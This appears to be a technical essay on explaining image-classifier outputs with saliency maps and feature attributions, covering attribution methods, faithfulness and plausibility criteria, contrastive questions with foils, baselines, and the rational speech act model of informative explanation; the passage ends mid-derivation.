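# Designing AI explanations that are informative to a particular human viewer

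## What saliency maps and feature attributions show

A saliency map is a coloured overlay on an input, usually a photograph or medical scan, that marks how much each part of the input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The colours represent a feature attribution, a set of numbers giving the contribution of each input feature (a pixel, a word, an entry on a loan form) to the output. Researchers devised both because the neural networks that now do most image recognition contain too many learned numbers for anyone to understand how they work by inspecting those numbers. A radiologist might see a saliency map beside a program's classification of a mammogram, and a developer might use one to find out why a program misclassified a sheep as a cow. What each of them learns depends on the model, what they already know, and the question they want to answer.

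### Scores and probabilities

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. For each class $c$ it computes a score $S_c$, a number with no particular scale, and the class with the highest score becomes the prediction. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Suppose a classifier with three classes scores a photograph 5 for song sparrow, 4 for house finch and 0 for boat. The exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6 and 1, so the probabilities are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%.

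It matters whether an attribution explains a class's score or its probability, because only the probability depends on the competing classes. Adding 2 to both bird scores leaves the odds between sparrow and finch unchanged but raises the sparrow's probability by about a third of a percentage point. Lowering the finch's score instead raises the sparrow's probability even though the sparrow's own score has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw scores to search for images typical of a class, because a search for high probability can succeed just by lowering the other classes' scores.

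### Three ways to compute an attribution

For their saliency maps, Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a particular image $I_0$. The weights of that function are the gradient, $w = \partial S_c / \partial I$ at $I_0$, which measures how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. One backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three gradients, so they kept the largest absolute value. These maps are speckled, and *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes their match with the regions a person would pick out as rough at best. A popular successor, Grad-CAM, takes its gradients at a late layer of the network,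 where each "channel" is a coarse grid recording where some learned pattern occurs in the picture. As the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients into one weight, adds up the channels using those weights, and keeps only the positive part, producing a smooth blob.

Hiding part of the picture and running the classifier again requires no access to the network's insides. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and with the face hidden but a ball still in view the top class became "tennis ball". Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered many places at once with random masks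 $M$ and defined the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

$$A(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

When a network also detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, the saliency map of Petsiuk and colleagues placed the evidence for "cow" on the one black sheep. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cuts the picture into patches of similar pixels, blanks out random sets of patches, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which patches remain. Each patch's weight in that model is its attribution. These methods give the classifier pictures unlike ordinary photographs, which can create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval piece of image on a plain canvas as a balloon.

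What a part contributes can also depend on what else is visible. Suppose a score is 0 with everything hidden, 1 with only the beak visible, 2 with only the wing, and 5 with both. Reveal the beak first and it earns 1, leaving 4 for the wing; reveal the wing first and it earns 2, leaving 3 for the beak. The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper in game theory on dividing a team's winnings, averages over the possible orders, so the beak gets 2 and the wing 3. With $F$ the set of all features and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in $S$ are known, the general formula is

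$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this formula. They proved that, among methods which explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the contributions add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model makes that feature count for more. The proof leaves open what "missing" means. One can fill the gap with values from other inputs, or average over inputs that share the visible features, and as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out,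 these agree only when the features are statistically independent. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a heat map should publish its assumptions too.

A program makes the picture by giving each number a colour and laying the colours over the image. LIME paints a whole patch in one colour, while Grad-CAM stretches its coarse grid to the size of the photograph. Depending on the method, red on a beak could mean that a slight change to those pixels would shift the score, that the score tends to be high when they are visible, or that the beak receives a large share of the total. Grad-CAM discards evidence against the class, and a gradient map without signs does not distinguish it from evidence in favour. The map also doesn't show which effects depend on several parts together. In the beak-and-wing example, 2 of the 5 points arise only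 when both parts are visible, but the map would show one patch worth 2 and another worth 3.

### Five things people mean by a good explanation

Researchers have judged explanations by several standards, often without saying which. Five of them need separate names.

| Property | What it measures | What a test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed | The model and its inputs |
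| Plausibility | How well the explanation agrees with human opinion about what should matter | People's own markings or ratings |
| Informativeness | How far the explanation moves a viewer's beliefs towards the truth about the model | The viewer's beliefs before and after, and the truth |
| Usefulness | How much the explanation improves the outcome of a decision the viewer has to make | The same task with and without the explanation |
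| Viewer satisfaction | How content the viewer is with the explanation | A questionnaire |

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that people should have no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model. The usual tests alter the input instead. Petsiuk and colleagues delete pixels from the most important downwards and watch how quickly the probability collapses. Other researchers take the region $R$ that an explanation picks out and compute two differences, writing $s$ for the model's probability for the predicted class, $x^R$ for the input reduced to that region and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input without it:

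$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, meaning that the prediction changes little when the model sees only the highlighted region, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that the prediction weakens when that region is removed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. For example, a sparrow's head may be nearly enough to support the prediction, but removing it may have little effect because the wings carry the same evidence. Another region may be necessary for the prediction but provide little support for it alone. They argue that the choice between measures should be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation.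 Calling an explanation faithful without naming the test is therefore an incomplete claim, though a useful one when the tests agree.

A saliency map can be faithful to the model without looking plausible to the viewer, or look plausible without being faithful. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025), a US Food and Drug Administration framework for medical devices, describes a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using the patient information printed in the background of the scan. A map that highlights the printing misses the tumour but correctly shows what the model used. A map that highlighted the tumour would look right to a radiologist but mislead her about how the classifier reached its result.

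The same framework nevertheless has evaluators check plausibility before faithfulness (which it calls "fidelity") and run human trials only on methods that pass both checks. That order seems wrong for its own example. If the classifier relies on the printing, every faithful map will score badly on plausibility, and the first check will remove the method that exposed the fault. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) puts faithfulness first because developers can test it without users.

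A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random content words whenever the output is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because they would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, but they would be misled about which words the classifier relied on. A viewer can also learn something true about a model that does not affect any decision she has to make.

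Satisfaction is the easiest of the five to measure and probably the worst guide to the others. Earlier user studies collected by Bove and colleagues found that explanations raise trust whatever their quality, and that people may believe they understand a system better than they do.

### One map, two viewers

Suppose the three-class classifier from earlier gets all its evidence from the bird. With the bird visible, the scores are 5 for song sparrow, 4 for house finch and 0 for boat; with the bird hidden, all three are 0. The attribution for "song sparrow" is then 5 for the bird and 0 for everything else. The map draws its strongest value in full red, so it shows a red bird on an untouched background. This map is as faithful as a map can be, since blanking out the background leaves the probabilities unchanged, while blanking out the bird lowers the sparrow's probability from 73% to 33%, the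 result of three equal scores.

A birdwatcher sees the map without the predicted label and wants to know which species the program predicted. She already knows that it identifies birds by their appearance. If the scores for sparrow and finch had been swapped, the map for "house finch" would have shown the same bird in red, so the map gives her no reason to change her mind about anything. She may still like it because it outlines what she would have outlined herself.

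She could answer her question from a label printed beside the map, without using the map. She would then probably ask why the program predicted a sparrow and not a finch. The red area produced both the sparrow score of 5 and the finch score of 4, but the map doesn't show which markings account for the difference. For that she would need a contrastive map, computed for sparrow against finch.

A developer looks at the same map, with the bird highlighted in red. She has noticed that most of the sparrow training photographs show the same garden feeder, and she suspects that the program has learned to recognise the feeder. If it had, the feeder would be red. For her, the map rules out a serious fault in this prediction, so she can look for other causes of the errors she is investigating.

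Real displays can also fail to answer the viewer's question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a map that highlights the texture of a dog's fur. The map may be informative to a person wondering why the model answered "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", but it is irrelevant to someone wondering why it answered "dog" rather than "cat". In a 2019 study that Bove and colleagues cite, doctors who helped design a diagnosis tool said they would prefer alternative hypotheses to the feature attributions it offered. Making those attributions more faithful would not have given the doctors alternative hypotheses.

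All the methods above take an image, a model and a class as input. These inputs are the same for the birdwatcher and the developer, so an explainer (the method or system that chooses what a viewer sees) with no other information has no basis for giving them different maps. To be useful to the birdwatcher too, it needs information about what she already believes and which possibilities she is trying to tell apart.

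## The alternatives an explanation has to tell apart

The birdwatcher and the developer both ask why the program predicted a song sparrow, but no single answer satisfies both. Philosophers studying ordinary why-questions in the 1970s addressed the same problem by treating part of the question as unspoken. The person asking has certain alternatives in mind, and a good answer explains why the fact is true rather than any of those alternatives.

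### Contrast classes and foils

The philosopher Fred Dretske published "Contrastive Statements" in 1972, and later writers credit him with the point that stressing one word can change what a sentence is about. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, apply this to the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Stressing "Adam" makes the question about why Adam, rather than someone else, ate the apple, while stressing "apple" makes it about why he ate the apple rather than something else. They call the possibilities under consideration the relevant alternatives.

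Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, turned the observation into a general form for why-questions: why P, in contrast to the other members of X? P is the fact, and X is a set of alternatives that he calls the contrast class. "He was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple instead of handing it back to Eve, but not why he chose an apple over other fruit. Speakers rarely list the alternatives because the conversation usually makes them obvious.

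Van Fraassen gives the example of paresis, a disease that only some people with untreated syphilis develop. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it, "He had latent untreated syphilis" is a good answer because it sets him apart from his brothers. But suppose she asks just after learning that everyone in his country club has untreated syphilis too. She is now comparing him with the other members, so the answer is still true but doesn't explain why he, rather than another member, has paresis. There may be no further explanation to give.

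Most AI researchers use shorter terms from Peter Lipton, another philosopher of science. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), Lipton called the event that happened the fact and the event that did not happen the foil. In "Why a sparrow and not a finch?", the sparrow prediction is the fact and the finch prediction is the foil. A viewer's relevant alternatives may include several foils.

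According to van Fraassen, an answer must favour the fact over the rest of the contrast class, but he found it hard to define "favour". One proposal he discusses, by Bengt Hansson, counts an answer as good if it makes the fact more probable than the average member of the class. By this test, taking vitamin C would explain recovery from a cold even if the vitamin did nothing, because nearly everyone who takes it recovers. The test compares the probabilities of recovery and non-recovery given the vitamin, but it doesn't compare taking the vitamin with not taking it. Attribution methods make that second comparison by changing the input. For a classifier, "favours husky over malamute" can therefore be defined precisely to mean that changing this part of the picture changes the husky score more than the malamute score.

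People with the same foil in mind can still want different explanations. Van Fraassen borrows an example about a fatal car accident, where a physician cites haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defective brake and a town planner the tall shrubbery at the bend. All four could be comparing the death with the victim's survival, but they care about different kinds of factor, and each holds fixed what another imagines changing. Likewise, a viewer who asks "Why sparrow and not finch?" might want to hear about the bird's markings or about the training photographs, and a saliency map can only show her the markings.

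### The argument for contrastive maps

Miller drew on a survey of more than 250 publications in philosophy and psychology to argue that AI researchers had relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He listed the contrastive nature of explanation first among his findings. Applied to saliency maps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person who asks why a model gave an output wants to know why it gave that output and not some alternative.
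2. A factor that supports the output and the alternative equally does not answer her.
3. A map computed for one class does not show which alternative it concerns.
4. She therefore supplies an alternative of her own, and the map may not tell that alternative apart from the output.

Miller reports an objection by Van Bouwel and Weber to the view that why-questions always have a contrast. They think that people often ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, wanting to know how it fits into the world. Such a question calls for an unbroken causal chain leading up to the fact. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* considers the reply that even "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be made contrastive without apparently changing its meaning, most obviously by adding "and not refrain from eating it". But Lipton showed that answering "Why P rather than not-P?" requires all the causes of P, so this reply preserves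 the general rule only by allowing contrasts that don't shorten the answer, which was what made them useful.

It seems better to weaken the first premise to "many viewers have a foil in mind", which is all that the case for contrastive maps needs. Miller cites user studies by Lim and Dey in which people often asked "Why not ...?" about applications that adapt to their surroundings. He also notes that people tend to ask about events they did not expect, and the foil is then the event they expected. Both points support the weaker premise, which also makes the case independent of a dispute about language. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) rejects a view on which the truth of an explanation depends partly on its contrast. Even if it is right, a map for the wrong foil can be true and still fail to answer the viewer's question.

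The premise about shared factors is better supported. In Miller's example, a woman called Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. Being hot explains why she opened the door instead of leaving it shut, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since it would have been a reason for either. The principle also makes some answers very short. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", it is enough to mention that the animal has six legs. That wouldn't explain why the program chose "beetle" and not "fly", since flies also have six legs. In a classifier, however, a factor can be shared to a greater or lesser degree. A dog's muzzle may raise two breeds' scores by almost, but not exactly, the same amount, so the rule has to concern the size of the difference.

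The weakest step is the claim that viewers supply their own foil. Miller says people are good at inferring a foil from language and tone, but a heat map has no tone. Elisha and colleagues warn that users may misread a map that lacks an explicit frame of comparison. That is plausible, but their experiments measured classifiers and did not involve viewers. A viewer might also have no foil in mind and take the map as a general picture of "what the model looked at".

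The remaining premise is that a one-class map does not show its alternative. This is true of the picture on the screen, but the calculation behind it may contain an alternative that nobody has told the viewer about.

### Subtracting one class from another

Suppose a classifier with three classes, husky, malamute and cat, is given a photograph of a husky. In this invented example, the middle columns show the local effect of two parts of the picture on each class's score, which is how fast the score rises as that part becomes slightly stronger. The last two columns show differences between these effects.

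| Part | Husky | Malamute | Cat | Husky minus malamute | Husky minus cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Eyes | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The plain husky map shows the muzzle as the strongest feature, at twice the strength of the eyes. But the muzzle supports "malamute" almost as strongly as "husky", so it does little to explain why the program did not answer "malamute". The eyes contribute 1.3 to the difference between those two answers, and the muzzle only 0.2. For someone who expected "cat", the muzzle matters most, contributing 2.9 to the difference compared with 1.3 for the eyes.

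To compute a contrastive map, a program applies an ordinary attribution method to the difference between two scores, $S_A - S_B$, where $A$ is the fact and $B$ is the foil. For a gradient method this is the same as subtracting the gradients:

$$\frac{\partial (S_A - S_B)}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial S_A}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial S_B}{\partial x_i}$$

Shapley values subtract in the same way, because the Shapley formula only adds up and averages differences in output. In the table, the "husky minus cat" column is close to the plain husky column because neither part changes the cat score much. A plain score map is therefore the map one would get for a foil that nothing in the picture supports or opposes. It is good enough for a viewer who wonders why the program did not answer "boat", though she may not need much explanation.

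The subtraction has to come before any step that throws information away. Plain Grad-CAM drops negative values and some gradient maps drop signs, so subtracting two finished maps would give a different result from mapping the difference. In their contrastive version of Grad-CAM, Elisha and colleagues put $s_{A,B} = S_A - S_B$ in place of the class score. With $F^k$ for a channel and $Z$ for the number of positions in it, the channel weights and the map become

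$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_{A,B}}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{A,B} = \sum_k \alpha_k F^k$$

They skip the step that deletes negative values, because a region that favours the foil is also part of the answer. They cite Wang and Wang's 2022 paper on a class-contrastive method, "Why Not Other Classes?", for this choice.

Showing a husky map and a malamute map side by side is a poor substitute. Each map scales its colours so that its own strongest region is full red, so the muzzle would be the reddest part of both. The viewer would have to notice that the eyes are half as strong as the muzzle in one map and about a fourteenth as strong in the other. Miller makes a similar complaint about systems that answer a contrastive question with two complete explanations and leave the person to find the difference.

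### The foils inside a probability

Many programs explain the probability of a class instead of its score, and this brings in foils without anyone choosing them. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives $\log P_c = S_c - \log \sum_k e^{S_k}$. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The last term is the average effect over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the probabilities for the photograph are 0.60 for husky, 0.38 for malamute and 0.02 for cat. The average effect of the muzzle is then $0.60 \times 3.0 + 0.38 \times 2.8 + 0.02 \times 0.1 \approx 2.87$, which leaves 0.13. The average effect of the eyes is 0.98, which leaves 0.52. The eyes therefore score about four times as high as the muzzle, even though the question didn't mention malamutes.

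It is easier to see what happened after separating the husky class from the others:

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x_i} = (1 - P_c)\left[\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{P_k}{1 - P_c}\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The bracket contrasts the husky score with a weighted average of its rivals' scores. In this photograph the weights are 95% malamute and 5% cat, so the result resembles the contrastive map for husky against malamute. If the probabilities of malamute and cat were swapped and every effect in the table stayed the same, the muzzle would lead by 1.11 to 0.52. The bracket is also the gradient of the log-odds of "husky" against "anything else", so it gives Lipton's "Why P rather than not-P?" a definite meaning for a classifier. In practice, the most probable rival dominates the answer to that question.

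The factor $1 - P_c$ also shrinks every attribution. When $P_c$ is 0.99, each attribution is a hundredth of the value in the bracket. A display that scales its strongest value to full red hides this shrinkage. Using the gradient of $P_c$ itself also multiplies every value by $P_c$, which doesn't change the ranking of the parts.

Two programs can therefore use the same network, photograph and predicted class, and draw maps that mark different parts as most important. Both maps may be faithful, one to the husky score and the other to the husky probability. A viewer could not tell from the caption "why husky" which one she has.

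### Contrasts between inputs

A second kind of contrast is between one case and another. The philosopher Khalifa points out that "Why did Jane, and not John, do well in chemistry?" needs a very different answer from "Why did Jane do well in chemistry and not in biology?" The first question compares two people on the same outcome, while the second concerns one person and two possible outcomes, like husky and malamute for a single photograph. Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish both from a contrast over time, as when someone asks why a program has changed its answer since last week.

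Shapley values always involve a comparison between cases, because a program has to replace the missing features with something. Researchers call this replacement the baseline, and the attributions explain the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

The choice of baseline can change which factor looks most important. In an invented loan program, an applicant's score is their income in thousands times 0.5, minus 10 for every missed payment. An applicant who earns 40 thousand and has missed two payments scores 0. The average applicant earns 50 thousand, has missed one payment and scores 15. Compared with that baseline, the applicant's income accounts for −5 and the missed payments for −10, so the payments look like the main problem. A neighbour whose loan the bank approved earns 70 thousand, has also missed two payments and also scores 15. With the neighbour as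 the baseline, the entire −15 gap comes from income. The comparison with the average applicant would not help an applicant who wonders why the neighbour got the loan.

A common baseline for photographs is a black picture. A pixel that is already black then gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, because replacing it with the baseline changes nothing. The map would therefore leave a husky's black nose blank even if the nose were essential to the prediction, and few viewers would realise that this was because the baseline is black.

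A program can combine the two kinds of contrast by computing Shapley values for $S_A - S_B$ against a chosen baseline. The result explains why this input favours husky over malamute by more than the baseline does. A viewer needs to know both the foil and the baseline to interpret this result correctly.

### Reference frame and granularity

Elisha and colleagues sort the questions a map might answer along two axes. Their "reference frame" separates plain questions about one output from contrastive questions. Their "granularity" separates questions about a narrow class, such as husky, from questions about a broad group, such as dogs. For methods with no contrastive or group version, they apply the usual calculation to a different combination of scores:

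| Question | What the method attributes |
|---|---|
| Why husky? | $S_A$ |
| Why husky and not malamute? | $S_A - S_B$ |
| Why husky and not another dog? | $S_A - \sum_{c \in G} S_c$ |
| Why dog? | $\sum_{c \in G} S_c$ |
| Why dog and not cat? | $\sum_{c \in G_A} S_c - \sum_{c \in G_B} S_c$ |

The formula for comparing a class with its group subtracts the sum of the other classes' scores, so it can count a feature they all share as evidence against the class. The "car" group that Elisha and colleagues use as an illustration contains ten classes, so the explanation for "Why sports car and not another car?" subtracts nine scores. If the wheels add 1 to every car's score, they receive $1 - 9 = -8$, and the map marks them as strong evidence against "sports car", although they do not favour any car over another. Subtracting the average of the nine scores would correctly give the wheels zero.

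For testing, Elisha and colleagues devised four metrics, one for each of the questions beyond plain "Why husky?" All four black out the most important 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and sum up the resulting curve by the area under it. The metric for two classes takes a map of what favours $B$ over $A$, removes the pixels it marks, and measures how far $A$ then leads:

$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\left[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\right]$$

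Here $f$ is a probability and $x_\alpha$ is the picture with the top fraction $\alpha$ of pixels blacked out. According to Elisha and colleagues, older contrastive metrics have defects: one omits the foil's probability, and another multiplies the two classes' probabilities, which can give a good map a poor score if the foil was improbable from the start.

They ran ten methods on two convolutional and two transformer image classifiers, with pictures from three public collections. The ten include Iterated Integrated Attributions twice, because it was in both the convolutional and the transformer group. It came first on all four metrics for every classifier and collection. For one of the convolutional networks on the ImageNet collection, it scored 25.1 on the two-class metric, ahead of Grad-CAM at 22.6, SHAP at 15.9 and integrated gradients at 13.5. Replacing the black pixels with blur or noise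 did not change the trends.

Three of the four authors had published the winning method in 2023. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, but it matters for how they interpret another result. Their method came only third among the convolutional methods on CDROP, an older contrastive metric. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP may fail to capture how well a focused map separates classes. A reader who didn't already believe their method was best could conclude instead that CDROP does capture this and the method is weaker at it. Only an independent test could decide between the two explanations.

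The higher scores on two of the group metrics do not support their further conclusion that groups are easier to explain than single classes. For "Why dog?", the metric averages the fall in probability over all the classes in a group, and every group has at least five classes. Probabilities add up to one, so the average fall cannot exceed 0.2, or 20%. The published scores for this metric go up to about 46, so they cannot be the printed formula's values expressed as percentages. Until the scale is clear, readers can use the scores to rank methods on one metric, but not to conclude that one type of question is easier than another.

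Elisha and colleagues adapted each method to the question before scoring it, so their main results compare contrastive maps only with other contrastive maps. They do not show how much worse a plain map would do on a contrastive question, which is the comparison that would matter most to the birdwatcher. None of the four metrics involves a person, so a high score means that the marked pixels separate the two classes for the classifier. Measuring informativeness needs a different experiment, one that tests whether a viewer can look at those pixels and say what separates a husky from a malamute.

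### Who picks the foil

In those experiments, the foil for a two-class question was the highest-scoring other class in the same group as the prediction. This rule takes little computation, requires no input from the viewer, and often makes sense. Lipton held that a contrastive question works best when fact and foil have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Two breeds of dog meet that condition better than a dog and a boat.

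The rule fails when the viewer is puzzled by something other than the model's closest decision. If a classifier labels a sparrow "boat", the closest class in the same group might be "canoe", but a viewer who can see a bird is not wondering why the label wasn't "canoe". A developer investigating the error would choose the correct label as her foil, however low its score. Using the runner-up among all classes would help her only if the correct label came second.

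Asking the viewer which alternative she has in mind is more reliable. Epistemologists have long had trouble saying what makes an alternative relevant, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* describes a proposal that the question under discussion supplies the alternatives. A viewer who types "Why not malamute?" into a text box supplies the alternative this way. Miller adds that a person who names a foil also points to the part of the model she doesn't understand. But she has to know what to ask, and the program needs a score for her foil. If she asks "Why not wolf?" and the classifier has no wolf class, the program has no wolf score to subtract.

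Often a viewer just asks "Why husky?" without naming the alternative she has in mind. Miller thinks the explainer then has to infer this foil, and he suggests using what people generally find abnormal, or clues such as gestures and gaze direction. The best foil to infer is the answer she expected, since that expectation usually prompted the question. An explainer might predict it from the mistakes she is likely to make.

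A wrong guess can mislead her without her noticing. If she expected "cat" and the explainer assumes "malamute", she will see a map that highlights the eyes more than the muzzle, although against "cat" the muzzle counts for more than twice as much as the eyes. Printing the foil next to the map, as in "husky, compared with malamute", would take only a few words and let her see that the comparison is not the one she had in mind.

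## Informativeness, usefulness and the rational speech act model

An explainer that has identified the alternatives the viewer has in mind must still choose which of many true things to show her. Speakers face the same choice in conversation. Philosophers of language have a theory of how speakers choose, and cognitive scientists have turned that theory into equations that predict what a listener will believe after hearing a message.

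### Grice's maxims and the reference game

The theory comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation". Grice held that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, and he set out what they expect in four groups of maxims. Speakers should be truthful (quality), give as much information as the conversation needs and no more (quantity), be relevant (relation), and be clear and brief (manner). These expectations let listeners infer things that the speaker didn't say. If a colleague mentions that she has read some of a contract, you will probably conclude that she hasn't read all of it, because a cooperative speaker who had read it all would have said so.

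In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman studied this kind of inference with a reference game, in which a speaker uses a single word to get a listener to pick out one of several objects. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through a game with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The word "blue" fits two objects, so its literal meaning leaves the listener with even odds. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only that object. A listener who takes this into account will lean towards the blue square, by 60% to 40% in the simplest version of the model.

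One can treat an explanation of a program's output as a move in the same game. The possible outputs (or facts about the program) replace the objects, and the things an explainer could highlight replace the words.

### Three layers of reasoning

Frank and Goodman's rational speech act model starts with a literal listener, who rules out whatever a message makes false and infers nothing more. Let $P(s)$ be the probability he gives to state $s$ beforehand, and let $[\![u]\!](s)$ be 1 if message $u$ is true in that state and 0 if it is false. After hearing $u$ he believes

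$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,[\![u]\!](s)$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one.

The speaker knows the true state and chooses a message by imagining its effect on this listener. She values a message by the logarithm of the probability that he would then give to the truth, minus a cost $C(u)$ for the effort of producing or understanding it:

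$$P_S(u \mid s) \propto \exp\bigl(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\bigr)$$

The number $\alpha$ is her rationality parameter. When it is close to zero she picks almost at random among the true messages, and as it grows she settles on the best one. Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from her choice, using Bayes' rule:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,P_S(u \mid s)$$

Suppose a program sorts mushrooms into three equally likely classes, A, B and C. The viewer can't see which class it predicted, and the explainer, as the speaker, may point out one feature. All three classes have gills (cue 1), A and B have a ring around the stem (cue 2), and only A has a violet cap (cue 3). If the cost term is zero and $\alpha$ is 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so the speaker uses each cue in proportion to the probability that the literal listener gives the true class after hearing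 it. For class A those probabilities are 1/3, 1/2 and 1. They add up to 11/6, so a speaker who means A uses the cues with probabilities 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11.

| Cue | Literal listener's beliefs (A, B, C) | Speaker's use of the cue if she means A, B, C | Pragmatic listener's beliefs (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all classes) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2/11, 2/5, 1 | 0.11, 0.25, 0.63 |
| 2 (A and B) | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 3/11, 3/5, 0 | 0.31, 0.69, 0 |
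| 3 (A only) | 1, 0, 0 | 6/11, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

On cue 2, the literal listener gives A and B 0.50 each. The pragmatic listener reasons that a speaker who meant A would have used cue 2 only 3/11 of the time, because she had a better cue, while a speaker who meant B would have used it 3/5 of the time, so he gives A 0.31 and B 0.69. If the program had predicted A, this true cue would have left him slightly further from the truth than when he started.

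How far the listener's belief shifts depends on what he assumes about the speaker. With $\alpha$ at 4 instead of 1, he would give A only 0.07. If the cap's colour were so hard to make out that cue 3 had a cost of $\log 4$, or about 1.4, he would give A 0.43, because the absence of that cue would be weaker evidence. If he believed that the explainer could not point to the cap at all, he would be back at 0.50. His prior also matters. A listener who initially thought A four times as probable as B would still favour A after cue 2, but at 0.65 rather than the 0.80 that a literal reading would give. Scontras and colleagues recommend comparing the two readings under the same prior to distinguish what a listener inferred through the choice of message from what he already believed.

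More layers can be added, with a speaker who plans for the pragmatic listener and a further listener who reasons about that speaker. In the mushroom example, one more round lowers A to 0.23 on cue 2. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that communication does not necessarily improve with each round. The sum of the randomness of the speaker's choices and $\alpha$ times the expected utility never falls from one step to the next, but the expected utility alone can fall, as it did in their simulation with $\alpha$ at 0.9. A more elaborate model of the viewer is therefore not necessarily a better one to design for.

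With equal priors, Grice's maxims become visible in the speaker's rule. Write $n(u)$ for the number of states in which $u$ is true:

$$P_S(u \mid s) \propto \left([\![u]\!](s) \cdot \frac{1}{n(u)} \cdot e^{-C(u)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Scontras and colleagues match the three factors to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. A false message scores zero, a message that fits fewer states scores higher, and one that takes more effort to produce scores lower. The basic formula has no counterpart to the maxim of relation, because it counts every distinction between states equally, whether or not the listener cares about it.

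### When an explanation carries no information

The blog post *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* applies this reasoning to attribution maps. It starts from a version of Bayes' rule, in which $x$ is the input, $y$ is the answer the viewer is trying to work out and $e$ is the explanation:

$$P(y \mid x, e) = \frac{P(e \mid x, y)}{P(e \mid x)}\,P(y \mid x)$$

The equation comes from writing the probability of $y$ and $e$ together in two ways, as $P(e \mid x,y)\,P(y \mid x)$ and as $P(y \mid x,e)\,P(e \mid x)$, and dividing both by $P(e \mid x)$. The fraction is the factor by which the explanation multiplies the viewer's belief in $y$. Its denominator is an average of the numerators for all the possible answers:

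$$P(e \mid x) = \sum_{y'} P(e \mid x, y')\,P(y' \mid x)$$

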